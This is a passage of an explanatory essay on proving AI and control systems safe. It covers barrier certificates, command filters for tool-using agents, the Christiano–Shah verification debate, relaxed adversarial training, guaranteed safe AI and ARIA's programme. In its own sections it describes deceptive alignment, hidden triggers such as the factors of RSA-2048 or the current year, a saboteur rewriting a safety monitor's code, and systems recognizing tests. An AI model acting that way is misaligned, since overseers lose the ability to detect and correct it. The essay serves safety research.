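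A verifier that bounds the controller separately gets a very different answer. It bounds the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, subtracts that range from the car's own range of −1 to 1, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten seconds its bounds reach almost 58 metres on each side of the centre, although the car is within a millimetre of it. This is the dependency problem again, compounded at every step of the loop.

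A barrier function proves safety without following the sets. It is zero or less at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and cannot go from zero or less to positive in a single step. For the car, |x| − 1 works, since |x| halves every second. One check over all the states in the lane then covers runs of any length, because a value of zero or less at one second guarantees the same at the next. A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero only at the target and falls at every step elsewhere, as |x| does here. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, lists barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics as the most common control certificates. Contraction metrics show that any two runs of a system draw closer together. Researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier or Lyapunov functions, and a verifier then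 has to check the conditions at every state.

When the surroundings involve chance, the function only has to fall on average. Suppose a robot stands on a walkway with its goal at square 0 and a drop at square 10. Each step takes it one square towards the goal with probability 75% and one square away with probability 25%. Let V(x) = 2ˣ. From square x, the average of V after one step is

0.75·2ˣ⁻¹ + 0.25·2ˣ⁺¹ = 0.875·2ˣ

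which is always less than V is now. A robot on square 2 starts with V = 4, and V at the drop is 1,024. If the robot fell more than once in 256 runs, those runs alone would push the average of V above 4, which is impossible because the average never rises. The chance of a fall is therefore at most 0.4%. Since V also keeps shrinking on average, the robot can't wander forever, so it reaches the goal with probability at least 99.6%. This is a reach-avoid certificate. The true chance of a fall is about 0.014%, so the bound is loose, but it contains no step count and doesn't decay as the run gets longer.

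*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) builds such certificates on the theory of supermartingales, quantities whose expected next value is never above their present one. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the general bound for systems in continuous time, which is that if a suitable function is β times as large at the unsafe states as at the start, the controller succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β. It also reports that existing neural controllers often fail to get a good certificate, which leaves engineers to retrain them with little guidance. It proposes training the controller and the certificate together. Checking a certificate's conditions remains difficult when the certificate is itself a neural network, so *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses polynomials instead.

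A reach-avoid certificate proves that a system reaches a specified goal. If the goal were "at the coin" and the proof covered levels with the coin anywhere, an agent that only goes right could not be certified. But a person has to write the goal as a set of states and supply the equations of motion, and the proof holds only for that goal and those equations. *VeRecycle* (2025) gives the example of water spilled where a system operates. The controller and the goal stay the same, but the spill changes how the system moves, so the old certificate no longer applies as it stands.

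### A chain with a camera in it

The lane-keeping car measured its offset perfectly, but a real car would use a network to estimate it from camera images. Assume-and-guarantee reasoning proves a property of each part separately, under an assumption that another part guarantees. Let e be the perception error, and let δ = 0.2 metres.

- Perception: whenever the car is in its lane, |e| ≤ 0.2.
- Controller: if the car is in its lane and |e| ≤ 0.2, it is in its lane one second later.

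The controller's guarantee follows from the next offset, x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e, whose size is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the car starts in its lane, it stays there indefinitely, and over time its offset shrinks towards 0.2 or less.

Being in its lane now guarantees that the car's perception is accurate now, which guarantees that the car will still be in its lane one second later. The argument moves forward in time, so it is not circular, even though perception is accurate only while the car is in its lane and the car stays there only because perception is accurate. The same calculation shows that the controller tolerates errors of up to 1 metre. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies this kind of tolerance in systems that observe the world imperfectly, examining how far the sensors' behaviour can depart from the model before a given policy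 loses more than a set amount of its value.

Each link takes something for granted:

| Link | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Perception error at most 0.2 m | The proof covers every picture the camera can take from inside the lane, and someone can say what the true offset is in each |
| Controller safe for errors up to 0.2 m | The car moves as the equation predicts, with no ice, gusts or steering delay |
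| The two fit together | Both use the same units, the same clock and the same definition of the lane |
| The first second | The car starts in its lane |

Local robustness certificates supply only a small part of the perception link. Suppose the network's estimate for one recorded picture is wrong by 0.1 metres, and a certificate guarantees that pixel noise within a ball around that picture changes the estimate by at most 0.05 metres. The error is then at most 0.15 metres throughout the ball. The certificates do not limit the error for pictures outside such balls.

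The complete chain would also hold for a car on its way to the wrong town.

### Standing in for the camera

Engineers can't write down every picture a camera might take, so some replace the camera with a generative model. This network takes the car's offset and heading, plus a few numbers for conditions such as lighting, and produces the picture the camera would take. Joining it to the perception network makes one larger network with perhaps half a dozen inputs. A verifier can then divide the ranges of those inputs into boxes and check every box, as it could for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Researchers have tried this with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera.

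The proof covers every picture that the generator can draw, but nobody can prove that real pictures are among them. Local certificates could extend the proof to real pictures if every real picture lay within ε of a generated one and the perception network had a guarantee for a ball of radius ε around every generated picture. The first condition is the harder one to meet. Even among handwritten digits, most new images are far from all 60,000 training images in the distance that certificates use, and road scenes vary much more.

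Another approach is to measure the perception error on real pictures. As with sampled prompts, if 3,000 random pictures all had errors below 0.2 metres, the rate of larger errors would be at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 pictures in a row without a larger error may be only 37%. The proof assumes there are no larger errors, but the car may well stay in its lane when there are some. If the car is at the centre and one picture is wrong by 1.2 metres, the car moves 0.6 metres and then recovers. If every picture is wrong by 1.2 metres in the same direction, the car leaves the lane after three seconds. A wet road or low sun would produce repeated errors like these, and a test on separate random pictures doesn't measure how errors cluster.

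Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, describes systems in which a network turns its input into a symbol, such as a grid cell or a pedestrian's likely intention, and explicit rules choose the action. Software can then compute strategies and bound their performance over a whole run, even against a worst-case opponent. In her parking and pedestrian examples, the network's input is a position or two successive positions, so the proof doesn't have to cover images. In another example, a network fitted to recorded data models the surroundings, and the guarantee is about that network. She lists developing methods based on meaning instead of changes to pixels as a remaining challenge.

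### Leaving the network out of the proof

A language model that sends commands to other software is also part of a closed loop, but no verifier can handle a network of that size. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) instead proves properties of a filter between the model and the software. Engineers describe the state as a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether an irreversible command has run. For each state, the filter lists the permitted commands, which always include one that hands control to a person.

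The certificate bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T commands. The calculation starts after the last command and works backwards. With no commands left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With k commands left, the risk is that of the most dangerous permitted command, averaged over its possible outcomes. Because the calculation assumes the worst controller that the filter allows, the bound holds even for a model that tries to cause harm. Engineers can also swap one model for another without redoing the calculation.

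The outcome probabilities come from logs, with a margin for sampling error, and the engineers must list every outcome a command could have. The margin can be large. For example, a command might have three possible outcomes, in a system with 50 combinations of state and command. If 1,000 logged uses of it did no harm, the formula still allows up to a 6.6% chance of harm per use at 95% confidence. Over ten uses in a row, the chance of harm could reach 49%. A low bound therefore depends heavily on forbidding commands that could do harm.

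In the experiments, seven controllers, six of them built on openly available models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. In a test with a hazard missing from the logs, a simpler method that relied on the logged frequencies wrongly certified the system as safe. Baheri and Wei's filter, which assumes the worst listed outcome for any command with too few logged uses, remained safe.

Their main assumption is that the yes-or-no facts capture everything that affects what a command does. If the outcome probabilities also depend on unrecorded history, by a total of at most η, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 over T commands. With η = 0.01, this adds at most 10 percentage points over 20 commands, but it can add 100 over 200 commands, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing.

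*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) outlines a stricter way to join certificates. Each command has a formal condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold afterwards, and a small program checks both. The state after each command must also equal the state before the next, so the certificates for single commands combine into one for the whole run. The combined certificate fails at the first unsafe step.

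These filters give assurance without any evidence about the model's aims, but only about the harms on their list. In Treutlein and colleagues' work, the saboteur disabled a safety monitor by rewriting its code. A filter that guards only against irreversible commands would have let the saboteur proceed, and its certificate would still have been true, because anyone with a backup can undo an edit to a file.

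## Certificates that include a statement of what is wanted

The command filter's certificate would have covered the attack on the safety monitor if the engineers had listed that edit as a harm. What a proof shows depends on its specification, and one way to judge a specification is to ask which systems fail it. The coin-seeker and the right-goer both satisfy "the action stays the same within 8/255 of every training frame", so a proof of that statement doesn't distinguish them. Only the coin-seeker satisfies "the agent reaches the coin on every level, wherever the coin is". Apart from the weak statistical evidence that any certificate may give, a proof gives information about a system's purpose only if systems with other purposes would fail its specification.

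### What designers can write down

Let f(x) be the action a network takes on input x. Designers might want a proof of any of these statements:

- Local robustness: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the certified ball.
- A prohibition: f(x) is outside a set B of forbidden actions, for every x in a range X.
- The designers' intent: f(x) is what the designers would want, for every x in X.

Local robustness is the easiest property to state because its standard is the network's own output, f(x), so people choose only the distance measure and the radius.

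A prohibition needs the sets B and X, which must come from outside the network. For the ACAS Xu networks, engineers could supply both, for example strong turns for B and encounters with large vertical separation for X. A command that deletes a backup also has a recognizable form. "Never help with fraud" is much harder to specify, because the same explanation of how companies approve invoices can help an accountant or a fraudster, so no list of forbidden texts can separate the two uses.

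Stating the designers' intent would take a program that returns what they would want in any situation. In a small world, such a program can be easy to write. CoinRun's code stores the position of the coin, so "the agent touches the coin on every level that the game can generate" captures the intent in one line. Elsewhere, the designers often haven't decided what they want. For example, nobody had settled whether the agent trained on yellow diagonal lines should follow the colour or the shape. Writing a specification forces that decision only if the writer thinks of a case that separates the two, such as a yellow gem.

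Prohibiting outcomes raises a further difficulty, which Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019. Suppose that a judge labels outcomes as catastrophic or not, and that the environment can do anything a computer could simulate. Then for any catastrophic outcome, some environment produces it whatever the agent does, so no agent can satisfy "never a catastrophe" in every environment. The specification has to either limit what the environment can do or judge the agent by its actions, for instance by whether it could have known that they would cause harm.

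### Proving that no input leads to catastrophe

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, chose to judge actions in his 2018 essay *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*. He imagined an overseer who can look at an input and the system's output and recognize a catastrophic one. Let C(x, a) be 1 if the overseer would call action a on input x catastrophic, and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is

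for every input x: C(x, f(x)) = 0

This is less demanding than correctness, since a system that does nothing satisfies it. Christiano narrowed it further by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system behaves oddly in a new situation but doesn't systematically work against human values, as when an agent freezes because the background changes colour. In a malign failure, the system applies its intelligence to the wrong goal. An agent that skilfully steers past the coin is closer to the malign kind, though nothing is at stake in a game.

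Christiano was most interested in malign failures, but he admitted that they can be hard to tell apart from benign ones. If a system predicts a person's preferences slightly wrongly and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction, a benign error leads it to work intelligently toward the wrong outcome. He hoped that the distinction would be clearer for systems built to accept correction, but called that hope highly speculative.

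Christiano objected that adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for catastrophic inputs and developers train the system on whatever it finds, always misses some failures. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, and a system in wide use will encounter failures that no laboratory had time to find. Verification would avoid this problem, but he named two obstacles. The first is complexity, the amount of computing the proof requires. He thought it manageable if developers can train the system to be easy to verify and if the property is an easy one that the system satisfies by a wide margin. The second is specification, which he said looked at first like an unfixable deal-breaker, but he offered three ways around it.

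The simplest approach is to train a model of the overseer and use it as C. The certificate then depends on the overseer model, which may be wrong. But this model doesn't need to run once the system is in use, so it can be very slow and thorough. Verification would then transfer the reliability of the slow model to a fast one.

Another way is to build up trust in stages, using what Christiano calls amplification, in which a person works with several copies of a model to answer questions too hard for the person alone. If developers had a trusted model of the person, they could derive a trusted model of the person with helpers, verify a faster system against it, use the faster system as the new helper, and repeat. Every later stage would depend on the first. Christiano suggested restricting the first stage to a narrow range of questions, using weaker models there, or replacing the person with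 a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules.

Christiano's last suggestion is to do without a full specification, and the toy network from the first section helps explain it. At (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.45, the lowest output any allowed input can produce is 0.1, so the answer never changes. Linear bounds fail to prove this because they replace the second ReLU with a sloping line. At the corner (0.55, 0.05) the real h2 is 0.5, but the line allows anything up to 0.7, and an attacker who could set h2 to 0.7 would push the output to −0.1. A proof by linear bounds in effect shows that even this stronger attacker fails, so it is valid when it succeeds, but it sometimes fails even though the answer can't change. Christiano proposed taking a program that recognizes catastrophes, extending it to judge the impossible situations such an attacker can create, and then training the system until the attacker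 can't find one that counts as a catastrophe. He conceded that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a certificate in the ordinary sense. Shah wrote that Christiano seemed to have a specific method in mind that Shah didn't understand.

### Shah's objections and Christiano's replies

Shah doubted that any of this could give a guarantee. Adversarial training might remove every catastrophic failure, but he saw no way for developers to know that it had. He also thought verification would not work on its own, because people can't write down a good specification of what they want. If verification is used only to pass guarantees from one model to another, he thought it possible in theory but very resource-intensive, because most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification and an overseer is slow to consult. Developers would also have to extend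 the overseer's judgements from the cases it had seen to all possible inputs.

Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the system should only make verification take somewhat more compute. Shah accepted this but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training did, and that the gap would widen in more complex environments. Christiano answered that this depends on the property. Verification might add little to the compute needed for training if the property is easy enough that a randomly initialized network or some small modification of the trained one satisfies it, while the task uses nearly all of the network's capacity. Shah agreed that his worry did not always hold and so was not a clear obstruction.

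Christiano's replies still leave the need to extend the overseer's judgement to every input. An overseer model is a trained network, so it can make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the system it evaluates. The proof would show that the system never does anything the overseer model labels catastrophic, which is reassuring only as far as the model's labels match the overseer's. Size is also a problem, because a verifier would have to analyse the system and the overseer model joined into one network, and the transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters.

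### Searching descriptions instead of inputs

An adversary may suspect that a catastrophic input exists and still be unable to produce it. For example, a network could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge and nobody has factored. Such an input may appear one day, but it can't appear in training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) builds on a suggestion of Christiano's to address this problem. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An amplified copy of the network examines the original and estimates how it would behave on such inputs, and training penalizes the network if the estimated behavior is bad.

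Hubinger's standard is acceptability, which he keeps separate from good performance. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. Let α stand for a description. He approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour in use as

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

where P(α) is the chance that an input fits the description. A trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000 and always causes bad behaviour scores 0.0001.

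For any single description, though, the product is the chance that an input fits the description and causes bad behaviour, which can't exceed the total chance of bad behaviour. If a network has ten separate triggers, each as rare as that one, and the adversary can describe only one at a time, the penalty is 0.0001 while the true rate is 0.001. The penalty equals the true rate only if the best description covers every failure. "Any input at all" covers every failure, but the examiner then has to estimate the overall failure rate with no hint about where to look. A low penalty therefore doesn't provide the upper bound on risk that a certificate would need.

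Hubinger also calculated how well good behaviour in training would predict good behaviour in use if a network couldn't tell the two apart. Suppose the network makes n decisions in training, all acceptable, and then m decisions in use. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is m/(m + n + 1). After a million acceptable decisions, the chance is about 1% over the next 10,000 decisions and 50% over the next million. He then considers a network that deliberately misbehaves at random, at the rate that gives it the best chance of getting through training without misbehaving and then misbehaving at least once in use. If such a network gets through training without misbehaving, the chance that it misbehaves in use is m/(m + n), which is almost the same. These results don't apply to a network that can tell training from use, for example by reading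 the year in its input.

One reader objected that training against the acceptability check could teach a network only to look acceptable. Hubinger called this one of the main concerns. He answered that the check has to work only until the network becomes deceptive, so the problem is ordinary overfitting. He hoped to use the check to enforce a simple condition that rules out deception, such as caring only about the immediate step. Nobody has shown that such a condition can be enforced in a capable system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) later included this kind of training in some of the proposals it compared.

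In AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into overseeing systems on tasks that are hard to judge and avoiding rare catastrophes. His team's *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) studied the second problem using a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued stories, and a classifier rejected any continuation in which someone got hurt, so the system drew new ones until the classifier accepted one. The team used ordinary adversarial training, in which people searched for injuries that the classifier missed and the team trained it on what they found. People could still fool the classifier afterward, but finding a new miss took them 26 minutes with the team's search tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. It is also far simpler to specify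 that someone gets hurt than to specify a catastrophe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Shah's other option was to limit what the environment can do, and a group led by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who then directed a British research programme on the subject, took it up. In *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, they gave the name guaranteed safe AI to approaches that combine these parts:

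- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, in a form that others can check.

The world model has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can give a probability, only a range of possibilities. A proof must hold across that whole range. For example, the robot on the walkway in the previous section stepped away from its goal, towards the drop, with probability 25%, and the average of V = 2ˣ was multiplied by 0.875 at each step. If that probability is q instead, the factor is 0.5 + 1.5q, which is at most 1 whenever q is at most one third. The bound of 0.4% on the chance of a fall therefore holds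 for every q up to a third, even if q is unknown or changes as the robot moves. If q could reach 40%, the factor would be 1.1 and the proof would fail.

Such a proof bounds effects, so it doesn't require knowing the system's goal. The command filter of Baheri and Wei is a small example of the same scheme. Its world model consists of yes-or-no facts and outcome probabilities, its specification is a set of unsafe states, and its bound holds even if the controller's goal is to cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such a proof, partly because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and partly because a deceptive system could recognize the test.

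Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*. They argued that people who want to be sure an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should impose those requirements and run only versions proven to obey them.

Critics object that a proof covers a system of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the design had no bugs for any legal input, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

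The critics also doubt that anyone can build world models for the threats that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that the risk of a given sequence being used harmfully stays below a set bound. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people seems to require a model of the human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. Even a perfect model of physics would need data about the starting state of the body it describes. Future AI might help to build the models, but Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI able to turn its own knowledge into formal models might have to be as capable as the systems people want to control.

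Defenders reply that this objection applies to a proposal few people make, and that a useful proof could cover something much narrower, for example that the machine can't synthesize certain known pathogens. They are right that this is feasible, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no model of the body. But a machine that meets this narrow specification could still make a new pathogen that isn't on the list. A list of sequences is easy to write because it leaves out what makes a sequence dangerous, just as local robustness leaves out what makes an answer correct. The narrow proof is still worth having, since a machine that can't make any listed pathogen removes a real danger, whatever the customer or the AI that placed the order intended.

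Another objection is that a buyer who receives a DNA machine with a proof has to verify that it is the machine the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. The user of a chatbot on a distant server has no way to do this.

### Where the British programme stands

The largest organized attempt to build such tools is run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It began in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks a proof before it allows an action. The programme has since changed course.

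ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains the first change. The programme was about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for writing the models and proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon, so he thought he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and ARIA cancelled the selection.

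Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director when he became technical advisor. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) reports that the £18 million set aside for specialized AI went into general tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems behind it, and ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems because, it said, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

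In a Guardian interview reported in *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, Dalrymple said that the science needed to guarantee the reliability of advanced systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage. ARIA's programme continues until the end of 2027, and its current funding round is open to proposals until 31 October 2026.

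The new direction also changes what the proof is about. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. If an AI writes the firewall and a small trusted program checks the accompanying proof, the AI's aims matter much less, because the proof covers the code. Dalrymple notes that such a checker is harder to game than a set of test cases, since the AI must prove its program correct in every case.

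The AI can still exploit a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. These two requirements are enough for sorting, and people have known them for decades. A firewall specification has many more, and someone has to notice if one is missing. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, so the programme funds tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also studies whose preferences a specification should reflect, since the people affected by a limit on acceptable risk may disagree about it.

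Ammann also discusses the buyer's problem. She observes that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it, and that someone who didn't produce it needs good reason to think it concerns the system in question. Her example is a regulator deciding whether to accept a company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof could support a step in this argument, such as "the filter never passes a forbidden command". The argument also needs other kinds of evidence that the list of forbidden commands is long enough and that the company really runs this filter.

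### Proofs that use a network's inner workings

Verifiers compute bounds from a network's weights without considering what its parts do. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to base proofs on an understanding of the network. They took 151 small transformers that had learned to return the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on how often each one answers correctly.

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof of its accuracy. Consider a network trained to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists would prove its exact accuracy. But if a researcher discovers that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can use a few thousand checks instead of millions. It can check that the larger number draws more attention in each of the 2,016 pairs of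 different numbers, check that each of the 64 numbers is copied correctly, and bound the influence of everything else. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

The influence of everything else turned out to be the main difficulty. A trained network contains many small leftover effects with no visible structure, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction at once. Ten effects of size 0.1 could add up to 1, though they typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs are effectively random. In a deep network the worst-case total grows with every layer, as interval bounds do, until it is too large to prove anything.

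The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on explanations that give up certainty to avoid this. A heuristic explanation estimates a network's average behaviour from its structure, and treats parts as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. Suppose a hidden neuron fires only if at least 46 of 50 yes-or-no features of the input are present, and each feature is present half the time. If the features are independent, the neuron fires on about one input in 4.5 billion. No feasible number of sampled prompts would reveal this, but one line of arithmetic on the weights gives the estimate. If all 50 features turn out to occur together in one document in a thousand, the estimate is wrong by a factor of millions, and the explanation has to include that fact. New information can overturn such an estimate, but not a valid proof.

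ARC reads the structure because of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training and testing in order to pursue another aim later. Its researchers want explanations that never rely on the observed behaviour of the whole network, its components, or complicated objects derived from it. They hope to break the network into pieces that can't work together to deceive the person examining it. ARC's example of an extremely bad way to do this is to examine one neuron at a time, on the grounds that a single neuron can't be deceptive. The neuron with 50 inputs shows one danger, since each feature it reads could be harmless on its own.

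Christiano had been optimistic about looking inside a network because training makes it intelligent, so any part that could pursue a wrong goal skilfully must have been active on the training data, perhaps to produce good behaviour. An examiner could therefore study the network on ordinary data without having to guess the trigger. He compared this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The aliens might conclude from testing that humans always solve the problems they get, but discover by reading their minds that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise. Shah thought that this kind of transparency would make networks safer, but that nobody could guarantee the tools would reveal every way to fail. Christiano also warned against using the tools to train away each problem they expose, because after many rounds only the incomprehensible problems might be left.

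### A goal would need a definition first

Gross and colleagues could attempt a proof because "the answer is the largest number in the list" is a precise statement. Proving that a network has a certain goal would require an equally precise statement.

One could say that a system has the behavioural objective R if, in every situation in a set S, it earns at least 99% of the best possible reward under R. This definition is workable if someone supplies R and S. In CoinRun, R is reaching the coin and S is every level with the coin in any reachable place. An agent that always goes right fails, but so does one that pursues the coin clumsily, so the definition mixes skill with aim. Proving that a system meets the definition would also require a model of the game. The result would therefore be a guaranteed-safe-AI proof with an unusually ambitious specification, and it would cover only situations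 in S.

An aim represented inside the network is harder to define. The definition must require more than that the network contains a score V and always takes the action V rates highest, because anyone can construct such a V for any network by giving 1 to whatever action the network takes and 0 to every other. By that definition, a table of moves has a goal, and so does the classifier that always answers "car". The further conditions might be that the network computes V before it chooses, that changing V changes the choice, and that V responds to the same thing in new situations. The CoinRun critic would fail the second condition if the actor ignored the critic when walking through the permeable wall, as one reading holds.

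Each condition leaves questions open, such as how large a change to V counts and which situations are new. Researchers can study the conditions by experiment with only a rough idea of what a goal is, as in the audits for planted objectives. Formal verification requires someone to turn that idea into a formula first, and the proof would then apply only to the formula.
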